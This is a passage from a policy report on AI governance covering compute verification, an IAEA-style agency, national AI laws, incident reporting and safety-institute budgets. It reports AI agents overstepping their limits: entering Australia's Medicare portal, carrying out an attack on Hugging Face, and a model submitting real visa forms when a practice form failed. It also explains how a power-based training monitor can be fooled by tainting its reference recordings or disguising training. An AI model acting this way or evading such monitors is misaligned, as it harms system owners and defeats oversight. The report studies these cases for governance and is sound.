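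At declared sites, inspectors could count chips, check the wiring and fit seals that show tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this as possible now, though it needs many people and leaves gaps between visits. Harack and colleagues expect intensive work at first, followed by random visits, visits after equipment changes, and "challenge" inspections when another party suspects cheating. Countries without frontier developers, such as Finland or Kenya, could train inspectors for this. However, inspectors would find it hard to tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

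### Measuring electricity

Electric current can help tell those uses apart. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, typically about once a second, and their power draw rises and falls with this cycle. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports measurements from a single Nvidia H200 chip. The researchers' program distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy using only the current, including on models it had not seen before.

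In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a detector that needs no examples of cheating. It learns what permitted work looks like on a particular chip and raises an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used one chip running a very small model, and the operator did not adapt its disguise to the detector.

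The monitor's weak point is the recordings of permitted work that set its alarm level. In one experiment, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings. The monitor then missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Someone outside the operator's control, such as a neutral inspector, would therefore have to supervise the recordings.

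A treaty is more likely to allow one power meter per building than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter. It detected at least 96% of large training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day's monitoring still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, this disguise also required roughly two to almost four times as much computing for the same result.

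These figures are encouraging, but they come from a model of a data centre, not a real one. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could be mistaken for training. If an agreement allowed training up to a limit, a verifier would have to recognise training and also estimate how much computing had taken place.

### Checks in the hardware

Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which keeps data secret while it is in use and can certify which code ran. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which participants could inspect code and then run it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing that data to each other. Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China.

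A new security feature inside the chip would take years to spread and would probably need help from Nvidia and Huawei. The other side would also have to trust the feature, but Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip for hidden functions without destroying it.

Separate devices look more promising for smaller states, because older factories can make them. They could record traffic between chips, or between a data centre and the outside world, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes. Harack and colleagues suggest installing three recorders, one from each party and one from a credible third country, with an alarm if their records differ. They thought some devices might take only months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and expect such methods to remain open to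 evasion until engineers have built and attacked them. Their caution seems justified, because the strongest evidence so far comes from single chips and small demonstrations.

### People as a source of evidence

A secret training programme needs engineers, and one of them might report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but their value depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. The value of interviews depends on how well interviewees can lie.

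A third country could offer a secure reporting channel, a visa and housing to an engineer who reports on her own government, but her relatives may be unable to leave with her. Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement depend on testimony alone, though testimony could help inspectors decide where to look.

### How nuclear inspection works

Norway's prime minister compared his proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Operators measure the material they hold, governments report it, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find. The inspectors use seals, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images.

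According to Krawec, the agency compares a state's declarations with what inspectors collect and with information from other sources, including the press. Each analyst follows a set of countries, and the agency reaches a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. No single source has to be complete, because another record may contradict a false declaration.

The inspectors work for the agency, not their home governments, although a state can reject an individual inspector. Members pay for safeguards mainly through compulsory contributions, with richer countries paying most, and some give more voluntarily. These arrangements give the inspectors more independence than an AI evaluator who needs a company's invitation.

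According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the IAEA. Most of them have no nuclear power stations, but they help to govern the agency and their citizens can work for it. States with little or no nuclear material can accept a Small Quantities Protocol, which suspends most routine reporting and inspection. Austria has no working nuclear power station, but it hosts the agency's headquarters in Vienna and safeguards laboratories at nearby Seibersdorf. An AI agency could likewise accept a short declaration from a country without large data centres, and another such country could provide a laboratory.

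States also get something in return for accepting inspection. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' commitment to pursue disarmament. An AI agreement could offer access to models or computing power, but the companies that own them would have to cooperate.

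The IAEA's record is mixed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits it with uncovering undeclared nuclear work in Iran and finding discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. But an Iranian opposition group had publicly identified the enrichment site at Natanz before inspectors visited it. Inspectors also can't force a government to stop a violation they report, and North Korea later built and tested nuclear weapons.

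### Where the nuclear comparison fails

AI has no equivalent to the quantities that nuclear inspectors measure. They can weigh plutonium and measure uranium enrichment, and the IAEA has official estimates of how much material a bomb requires. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cap training compute, but their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Better training methods also keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so a limit that is strict today could be useless in a few years. Limiting abilities instead would bring back all the difficulties of evaluation, with the added problem that the tested state wants to pass.

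Copying is a more basic problem. An inspector may notice that a kilogram of plutonium is missing, but stealing a model leaves the original in place, and anyone can copy an open-weight model thousands of times. Chips also give off no radiation that would help inspectors find them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses earlier work by Baker, who thinks verification may still be manageable if states concentrate on hardware. That is plausible for new frontier training runs, which need a great many chips, but it offers little help after a dangerous model has escaped, because running a copy takes far fewer.

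Nuclear plants also have secrets, but most of a frontier AI developer's commercial value lies in its code, data and model parameters, which may also have military value. An inspector with full access could remember a training method or smuggle out a file, so each state will want more access to the other's developers than it is willing to allow to its own. Automated checks that reveal only whether a developer has complied could reduce this conflict, if both states trusted the computer running them.

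Critics of the comparison also say that states agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on the danger from AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* replies that safeguards grew gradually, and that the first guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors. An AI agency could similarly start with a few large data centres, but the two leading countries would still have to let inspectors in.

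The biggest weakness of the comparison with the IAEA may be that the agency mainly checks states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept its safeguards only on facilities they offer. A useful AI agreement would have to begin with the United States and China, so the closer precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites without a neutral agency.

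### Could a neutral state check the two leaders?

The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals with about $10 million to distribute, lists "neutral parties for agreement verification" as a role open to middle powers. Its ten examples of middle powers are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland. All but Singapore and Switzerland are treaty allies of the United States, so China has little reason to regard the other eight as neutral, however skilled they are.

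In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the commentator tomsmilton argues that Britain should build on its AI Security Institute, which he describes as the only non-American government body to receive Claude Mythos for safety testing. That access is good evidence of expertise, but China may also see it as evidence that Britain is too close to the United States.

Harack and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for a neutral role, a data centre in a third country that both sides would build, inspect and guard. Each side would train models at home while its machines produced cryptographic commitments, and would later send the relevant data to the neutral site. A computer there would check that the data matched the commitments and run the other side's secret tests on it, and only the results would leave the building.

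Nothing would enter or leave without both parties' consent, and each party could keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines in an emergency. The host would supply land, electricity and legal protection but would not see the data. Harack and colleagues expect the host to gain little diplomatic power, especially if several countries hosted such sites, because then no host could extract concessions by threatening to close its site.

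Construction of a neutral data centre could start soon, but no publicly known method would secure it against the best state hackers. Cutting it off from all networks would help, but both parties would then need another way to monitor it continuously. Until engineers solve these problems, the centre would suit commercial models better than military ones.

A neutral state would need several things from both governments before it could do this work:

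- matching declarations of chips and large training runs, with the right to ask about gaps
- permission to bring instruments and inspectors into data centres, and protection for those inspectors from arrest or expulsion
- agreed rules for an ambiguous alarm, including who may order a further inspection
- money that neither side could withdraw after an unwelcome finding.

Either government could refuse for understandable reasons. American officials would worry that a foreign site might leak a model to China, and they may trust their own intelligence agencies more than Swiss inspectors. A full inventory of China's chips could expose illicit imports and show the United States how well its export controls are working. Both governments would hesitate to admit inspectors to data centres that also serve their armed forces.

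*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would give smaller states a limited role. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and the treaty would support each country's own efforts to check the other's compliance. Its drafters also prefer a small number of parties, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. This arrangement is closer to how the nuclear powers have checked each other, and it seems the more likely model for a first US-China agreement.

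Neutral states could still do narrower jobs within it, such as supervising reference recordings, building the third recorder or hosting a laboratory. They would be less useful as judges, because if Singapore reported that one of the two had cheated, the accused government could reject the finding and Singapore could do little about it.

There is some Chinese interest in outside checks. A World Internet Conference report recommends coordinated verification so that others can compare safety commitments and track them over time, although the report does not represent any government's position. Other states can start work before the two governments are ready. Krawec suggests a public database of company announcements, research papers and chip shipments, which needs no one's consent. Kimpson, who works in Melbourne, needed only one chip and a current probe for his experiment. The next step could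 be a test on a public supercomputer in Finland or Japan, where one team runs declared work while another tries to hide a training run from the meters.

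## Laws, regulators and incident response

An inspector may find an undeclared training run, and an evaluator may find that a model attacks systems it was told to leave alone, but only a government with suitable laws can order a company to stop. Most governments wrote their laws to address other problems. The most detailed evidence comes from an August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues, which examines the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China.

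### What twenty jurisdictions have put in writing

Schwab and colleagues recorded individual provisions in AI policy to see who has to do what and what happens if they don't, whereas most trackers list a country's laws and strategies. They covered the EU, Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. They chose these partly for regional spread and partly for the languages the team could read, so the results don't describe middle powers in general.

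The researchers looked for provisions in four areas:

- **Systemic risk assessment.** Someone has to work out whether a model could cause harm on the scale of a whole sector or society.
- **Evaluation and verification.** Someone has to test what a model does, or audit and certify claims about it. (Verification here has nothing to do with treaties.)
- **Prohibitions and monitoring.** The law bans a use, an ability or a result, or makes someone watch for it.
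- **Serious incident reporting.** Someone has to notify an authority after grave harm, such as a death or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Researchers could record that a country had no provision only after they had searched all the relevant official sources with a fixed set of terms, and an outside expert had seen the results without naming a document they had missed. If they could not complete the search, they entered "coverage uncertain", so that an incomplete search would not be mistaken for the absence of a rule. South Africa, which withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, has no provision in any of the four areas.

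Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three areas, but only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together more than half, while ten jurisdictions have none. Britain has twelve, all in two statutes on online safety and crime, and none of the twelve puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

The bans are a poor match for the dangers evaluators look for. Of 127 bans, 90 concern what people do with AI and only 24 concern what a system can do. Evaluators can test for an ability before a model is released, but regulators can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has misused the model. More than half of the bans don't specify who should detect a breach.

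Six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are binding. Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. But in the body of the paper, they list Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as a binding duty that applies to the company that built the model. Either the abstract is too strong or the Korean article is weaker than the body of the paper implies. Either way, at most two of the twenty jurisdictions have created such a duty themselves.

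The paper is a draft, and its authors are still revising the data. They used AI models to help extract much of the material and translate laws from languages the team could not read well, including Korean and Hebrew. They left out defence and national security, where governments may have strict unpublished rules. They based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which made the EU likely to look the most complete. The largest limitation is that they recorded what the documents require but did not observe whether anyone files reports or acts on them.

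### From a finding to an order

Suppose Australia's AI Safety Institute discovers that a chatbot will guide a beginner through an attack on a water company. Several things have to be in place before the finding can force a change:

- a legal duty that the developer has breached
- a regulator whose mandate covers the breach
- a power to demand the company's records, because the company may dispute the result
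- a sanction that costs more than complying would
- a company, or at least an office or some revenue, that the sanction can reach.

The institute has no enforcement powers, so it would have to persuade the company or find another authority. Eleven jurisdictions in the sample have an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

Purpose-built AI regulators are rare. Schwab and colleagues count 144 public bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI, and about four in five existed before they were given an AI mandate. These older bodies are mostly ministries, financial supervisors, data-protection authorities and similar institutions. Only four of the 31 bodies created specifically for AI have enforcement powers: the AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill.

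Giving responsibility for AI to an existing regulator has advantages. A bank supervisor already knows the firms, can ask for their records and can punish them. The Emirati central bank's 2026 guidance on AI is formally only advice, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. The industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as machines, according to an expert the researchers interviewed.

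A bank supervisor can discipline a bank for using an unsafe model but has no authority over the company that trained it. Schwab and colleagues regard this focus on use as a design choice rather than a failed attempt to govern developers. But regulating use does not help when an agent run from abroad breaks into a system whose owner never chose to use the agent.

### What the EU can do

The AI Act comes closest to meeting all the conditions. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test their models, including with adversarial attacks, to assess and reduce the risks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, three days after Schwab and colleagues stopped collecting data.

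Under Articles 91 to 93 of the act, the Commission can first demand documents and information from the provider. If these aren't enough to establish whether the provider has complied, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or by other means. It can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

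The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine them for withholding information or refusing access. Providers outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it before they offer a model there, so that the regulator has someone to contact.

No other evaluation body in the sample has a comparable right of access. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from unreleased models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Britain's AISI needed weeks of talks with developers and the American government this autumn to keep its access, the British AI minister told Parliament (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). It has since begun evaluating models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

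If the US government issued a similar order, the European Commission might fine a developer for refusing access that the order forbade it to give. The Commission would be within its rights under EU law, but it might still not get access to the model.

The duties also have gaps. Article 55 allows a company to do its own testing. A 2025 code of practice gives much more detail, including on the risks of loss of control and of models helping with biological weapons, but it binds only the companies that signed it. Even signatories are not legally presumed to comply, because that requires following a harmonised European standard, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, removed the Commission's power to make such a code valid for all companies.

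The AI Office also needs the expertise to understand what it obtains. It has sought outside help in five areas of systemic risk, and METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has a contract to support the Office's methods for assessing loss of control. The Commission has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027, which could be more than a year after its enforcement powers began. The British institute already has more than 100 technical specialists but can't compel a company to do anything, so an institution with both its expertise and the EU's legal powers would be stronger than either.

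The AI Act divides enforcement between the Commission, its AI Office and national authorities. Prabhakar and colleagues argue that this works only if these bodies coordinate and have enough capacity. Contracts with outside specialists can fill some gaps quickly, but the Office still needs its own staff to judge the contractors' work and defend a decision in court.

### South Korea, Japan and Brazil

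South Korea is the only country in the sample that has, on its own initiative, passed a law imposing binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. Its Framework Act of 2025 and a decree of 2026 require AI companies to assess and manage risks. The decree also defines a class of especially advanced models, which must be state of the art, have used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, and meet a test of severity.

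The EU's threshold is ten times lower and is enough on its own to create a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can try to rebut. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore normally face the stricter European duties but fall outside the Korean class. The Korean act also doesn't list biological weapons or loss of control among its risks, and it contains no channel for reporting serious incidents. A draft notice on the operators of high-performance models was open for consultation in the summer and may fill part of that gap.

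Japan relies much more on persuasion. Prabhakar and colleagues say its AI Promotion Act works through guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. Schwab and colleagues found 25 Japanese provisions on general-purpose AI, none of them in binding law. But a Japanese expert told them that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

Government purchasing puts some pressure on companies to follow that guidance. A 2026 guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to the Japanese government to have their systems tested before release and checked again after a major model update. A company that depends on public contracts has a strong reason to comply. A foreign developer with few Japanese government customers has less to lose, and Japan's informal authority over it is probably weaker.

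Brazil's legislature has had a general AI bill before it for more than three years. Meanwhile, binding rules have come through criminal, electoral and judicial law. The most complete are those adopted in 2025 by the National Council of Justice, which governs the country's courts. They require courts to audit their assessments of AI's impact and to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours, and they provide for corrective action.

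This works because the council and the courts belong to the same state, so the council knows where every court is and already has authority over it. However, the resolution does not require the company that made a judge's AI model to report anything. The pending bill would extend duties to such companies, but it leaves the deadline for incident reports to sectoral authorities, which have not yet set one.

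### Who has to report an incident

A duty to report is hard to enforce unless the law specifies who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens to those who fail to report. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, 19 of which state no consequence for failing to report. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, which is consistent with the low readiness grades for incident reporting. Outside the EU, no provider of a general-purpose model is under a binding duty to report a serious AI incident.

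| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Fine |
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to public authorities | Serious incident | Set periods, depending on the incident | Fine |
| Brazil, judicial resolution | Courts, to another judicial body | Adverse event involving generative AI | 72 hours | Corrective action |
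| India, cybersecurity guidance | Organisations, to the national computer emergency team | Certain cyber incidents, including AI-assisted ones | 6 hours | None stated |
| South Korea, financial guidelines | Financial companies, to their supervisor | AI incident that could grow into systemic risk | "Immediately" | None stated |

India and South Korea send reports of AI incidents through existing channels for other incidents. This saves time, but the old criteria for what must be reported can remain in place. For example, a rule that requires companies to report losses of personal data may not cover a break-in by an AI agent that takes none. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority avoided this problem by telling banks and others to report suspicions that arise specifically from generative AI or deepfakes.

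No jurisdiction in the sample has a binding duty to report near misses, meaning events that nearly caused serious harm. The EU's voluntary code covers them, but the developer, which has the most to lose from a report, decides whether a near miss has undermined its case that the model is safe, and therefore whether the regulator receives a report. Under the Korean guidelines, financial companies should report as soon as they are concerned that an incident may occur. This is a better trigger, although the guidelines are a weaker document than the EU code.

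India's plans for a national AI incident database include a promise not to punish those who report. This makes sense for near misses, where the aim is to learn from mistakes that people could easily hide. It would be a poor rule for a company that conceals a serious break-in, so a law probably needs to penalize hiding large incidents as well as protect those who report small ones.

None of the twenty jurisdictions gives anyone the job of combining all the reports. If an agent fails in the same way in ten countries and causes little harm in each, ten authorities may each see a minor event, or nothing at all. A fault shared by several companies' models could go unnoticed for the same reason.

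### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. By October Kanishka Narayan was using the case as a warning to Britain. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* quotes him relaying the Australian government's account that no personal medical records are known to have been accessed and that there is no evidence of a wider compromise.

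Before a government can respond properly to such an incident, someone must recognise that an AI agent was involved and trace it to whoever was running it. The developer and the victim may each have only part of the evidence. The developer can see what its agent did but may not realise that a system the agent reached was real or off limits, and the victim can see an intruder without knowing where it came from.

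The attack on Hugging Face in July shows how incident response can go wrong even between two technology companies. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A rule requiring developers to report an incident as soon as they know they are responsible would have produced no report for a week, even from an honest company.

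Anthropic took longer to disclose an incident involving one of its models. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October, about five months after the first applications.

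The department processed none of the applications and said that its systems were never compromised. But an official who receives an incomplete visa form may have no reason to suspect that it came from an AI agent. Twenty such forms, spread over several months, could easily look like they came from applicants who had given up halfway.

Australian officials would have been in a similar position with the Medicare portal. Their server records could show when a visitor arrived, which internet address and account it used, and what it requested and received. The officials could use these records to close the entry point and check whether anyone had opened patients' files.

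Australia could not tell from the records which model had been used, what instructions it had, or whether it understood that it was entering a real government system. Nor could it tell whether the same agent had entered other countries' health systems that week, or whether OpenAI still held a copy of anything the agent had seen. To find out, Australia needed OpenAI's logs, including the agent's written reasoning. Even an excellent AI safety institute in Canberra could not reconstruct those logs by testing the public version of the model afterwards.

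Australia's AI rules gave it little power to demand information from developers about serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues found only two Australian provisions on serious incident reporting, and the one that covers developers is in guidance that does not bind them. Other laws, such as those on computer intrusion, might have helped, but a prosecutor has to suspect a company before asking it for evidence.

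If the agent opened no medical records and disrupted no services, the event would probably not count as a serious incident under the international definition that Schwab and colleagues use, which requires grave harm. It would be a near miss, and neither Australia nor any other jurisdiction they studied imposed a binding duty to report near misses. Yet a government would want to know that an agent can enter a national health portal before one does more damage.

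On its own, a state can block the agent's connection, cancel the account it used, repair the portal and warn other agencies. Only whoever is running the agent, or the company that rents out the machines it runs on, can stop the agent itself. If a developer's own agent strays during a test in California, Australia's fastest remedy is to phone the right person at the company, so it helps to know who that is before an incident.

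### New reporting rules in 2026

British legislation is already moving towards requiring victims to report incidents. In March, Narayan (2026) explained in a written parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make providers of essential services report more kinds of harmful cyber incident to their regulators. On 12 October he announced that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI-enabled attacks and loss of control, including how organisations could identify and report near misses.

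Accounts of this announcement differ in how firm it was. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the bill would be amended. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the government as considering how to use legislation to mandate reports of serious AI incidents. Chatham House's description is safer, because Narayan's written statement to Parliament promised only to consider proposals.

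Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI's effects on society, objects in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She also warns that a reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident.

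If only operators had to report incidents, a hospital would have to explain an intrusion it may not understand, while the developer with the logs could stay silent. But the Hugging Face case shows that requiring reports only from developers would also miss incidents, because the victim may know first. An authority that received reports from both could compare them, and might notice that an unexplained intrusion into a hospital's server in Leeds happened during a developer's test the same evening.

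In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre, AISI and the department responsible for digital policy are also planning how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. In two pilot programmes, officials used frontier AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses across 548 collections of government code. Work like this requires only ordinary access to a capable model, with no further agreement from its developer, and it also protects against human attackers.

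The American rules matter more to other countries because most of the developers are in the United States. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A draft federal bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June could displace some of these laws. It would require independent safety audits and incident reports, but Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that it would also override state laws on model development for three years.

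On 25 June, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a separate bill that deals only with reporting, the AI Incident Reporting Act (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Under the bill, as described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Department of Commerce would decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it, and the department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours.

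The reportable events in Moran's bill include a model that tries to resist shutdown or evade oversight, theft of a model's parameters, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI without human help. Developers would have to report some of these events before anyone was harmed. If Congress passed it, the bill would be stronger on near misses than the laws Schwab and colleagues examined.

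The White House moved faster after the visa applications became known. Its new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. Hoefer reports that Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, is to work out how companies will alert the federal government. Three American agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. Companies that need the White House's goodwill may well comply with its demand, but a later administration could drop it without changing any law.

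Hoefer thinks a shared factual record will make it easier for governments to deal with AI's harms. These American measures would create one within the US government. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department share reports with intelligence agencies and police where appropriate, but its published summary does not mention foreign governments. Under such a law, the US government could learn of a break-in like the one at Medicare within a week of the developer discovering it, while the Australian government would still depend on someone choosing to tell it.

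## What participation costs and who pays for capacity-building

Australia, like any other government, could use an American warning only if it had staff who understood it. Some of these staff would test models, while others would question companies or follow negotiations abroad. The government would have to pay all of them even in years when nothing went wrong. Pay is governments' greatest weakness in hiring such people, because the companies whose models need testing can pay them far more.

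### What Britain and the United States spend

Britain plans to spend about eight times as much a year on its AI Security Institute as the United States is spending on its counterpart this year. The British science ministry, DSIT, says the institute's budget was £66 million for 2025/26 and will be £60 million, or about $80 million, in each of the four following years. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026), the source of that exchange rate, puts the American institute's funding at about $10 million this year. It also reports that the British institute has £360 million of government money behind it, which is 48 times the American figure, but that total must cover several years.

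In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. If the government spreads this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year in total. The same package includes £130 million for two cyber-defence projects, since the weaknesses that testers warn about also need to be repaired.

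The American body, which until October was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which asks the House's budget-writers for more money, says Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion in the last budget, including $55 million for AI research and measurement. CAISI's share was $10 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, adds half of a two-year government loan to that share, for a total of about $15 million.

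| Body | Period | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | 2025/26 | £66 million (about $88 million) |
| British institute, before the October addition | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million (about $80 million) |
| American centre | Fiscal 2026 | About $15 million, including the loan |
| American centre, as requested | Fiscal 2027 | $28 million |
| American centre, IFP's minimal version | | $26 million |
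| American centre, IFP's full version | | $84 million |

*NIST Budget Update*, by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), summarises the president's budget request for 2027. The request would more than double the centre's base budget of $11 million, but cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. That cut would shrink the laboratories from which the centre might borrow specialists.

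Even the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute is small by the industry's standards. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a forecast that training a single leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027, which would fund the institute for more than twelve years at its planned budget. Rich states also accept help from the companies they are supposed to examine. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a new British laboratory for biological threats up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than three times the institute's planned annual budget.

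### Competing with the developers for staff

The British institute has roughly 100 employees. Those below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many gave up pay packages worth several million dollars at AI companies to work there. The New York Times reports that some call the work a government "tour of duty".

Britain's institute can attract engineers partly because it offers things other than money. Its testers work on unreleased models, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also advised the prime minister. An institute limited to public versions of models would have much less to offer an ambitious engineer. Matching the companies' pay isn't realistic. Ten evaluators on $2 million each would cost $20 million a year, more than the American centre's budget for fiscal 2026.

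Avoiding conflicts of interest can make the financial sacrifice larger. Ian Hogarth, who cofounded the British institute and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, according to the newspaper. A new institute has to ask recruits to sell their stakes in AI companies or accept evaluators who would profit if a model passed.

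Salaries are lower in most other countries, but the gap may be smaller for these jobs. An engineer in Nairobi who can analyse the inner workings of a frontier model may be able to work remotely for a foreign company, and governments that ignore this when setting civil-service pay will leave posts empty.

### The yearly cost of ten evaluators

The figures below apply the published assumptions behind IFP's American estimates to a much smaller team of ten evaluators, enough to cover one field such as cyberattacks reasonably well. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for each post, close to the top of the ordinary British scale, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover other employment costs. It expects one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, or two for this team.

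The last column assumes that staff cost a third as much as in the United States, while outside specialists and compute cost the same. The one-third figure is an illustration, and a government would have to replace it with one based on its own salaries.

| Item | Assumption | American staff costs | One-third staff costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 10 posts at about $350,000 | $3.50 million | $1.17 million |
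| Support staff | 2 posts at the same rate | $0.70 million | $0.23 million |
| Other overheads | 10% of staff costs | $0.42 million | $0.14 million |
| Outside specialists | 10% of the American subtotal | $0.46 million | $0.46 million |
| Compute | 8% of the American subtotal | $0.37 million | $0.37 million |
| Total | | $5.45 million | $2.37 million |

Cutting staff costs by two-thirds lowers the total by only 56%, because the team still buys compute and foreign expertise in dollars. A poor country therefore saves less than you would expect from its low wages, and a fall in its currency could leave the team short of money halfway through the year.

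The compute allowance is enough for testing models through a paid connection. The median cost of a successful GPT-6 Astra run on the British cyber range Zero Energy is $429, so the allowance would pay for about 860 runs at that price. Building such a range is more expensive. If five of the ten evaluators spent five months on it, their time alone would cost about $730,000 at American rates. IFP's full budget for the American centre also allots more to developing evaluations and standards ($24.6 million) than to running evaluations and monitoring the field ($13.7 million).

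A small institute should assume that it will have to pay for new tests every year. IFP expects evaluations to run for many years without major updates, so that the staff who build them can later move to other work. That is too optimistic, because GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a test that took AISI five months to build, on its first attempt.

British experience also suggests the estimate in the table is low. AISI's planned budget works out at about $800,000 per employee, so a team of twelve would cost $9.6 million. Some of the difference probably comes from outside research and the security an institute needs before a developer will trust it with an unreleased model. For a rich country, $5 million to $10 million a year seems reasonable. A poorer one might manage on $2.4 million if it tested mainly open-weight and public models, although it would need extra money for a secure building or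 specialists in biological weapons.

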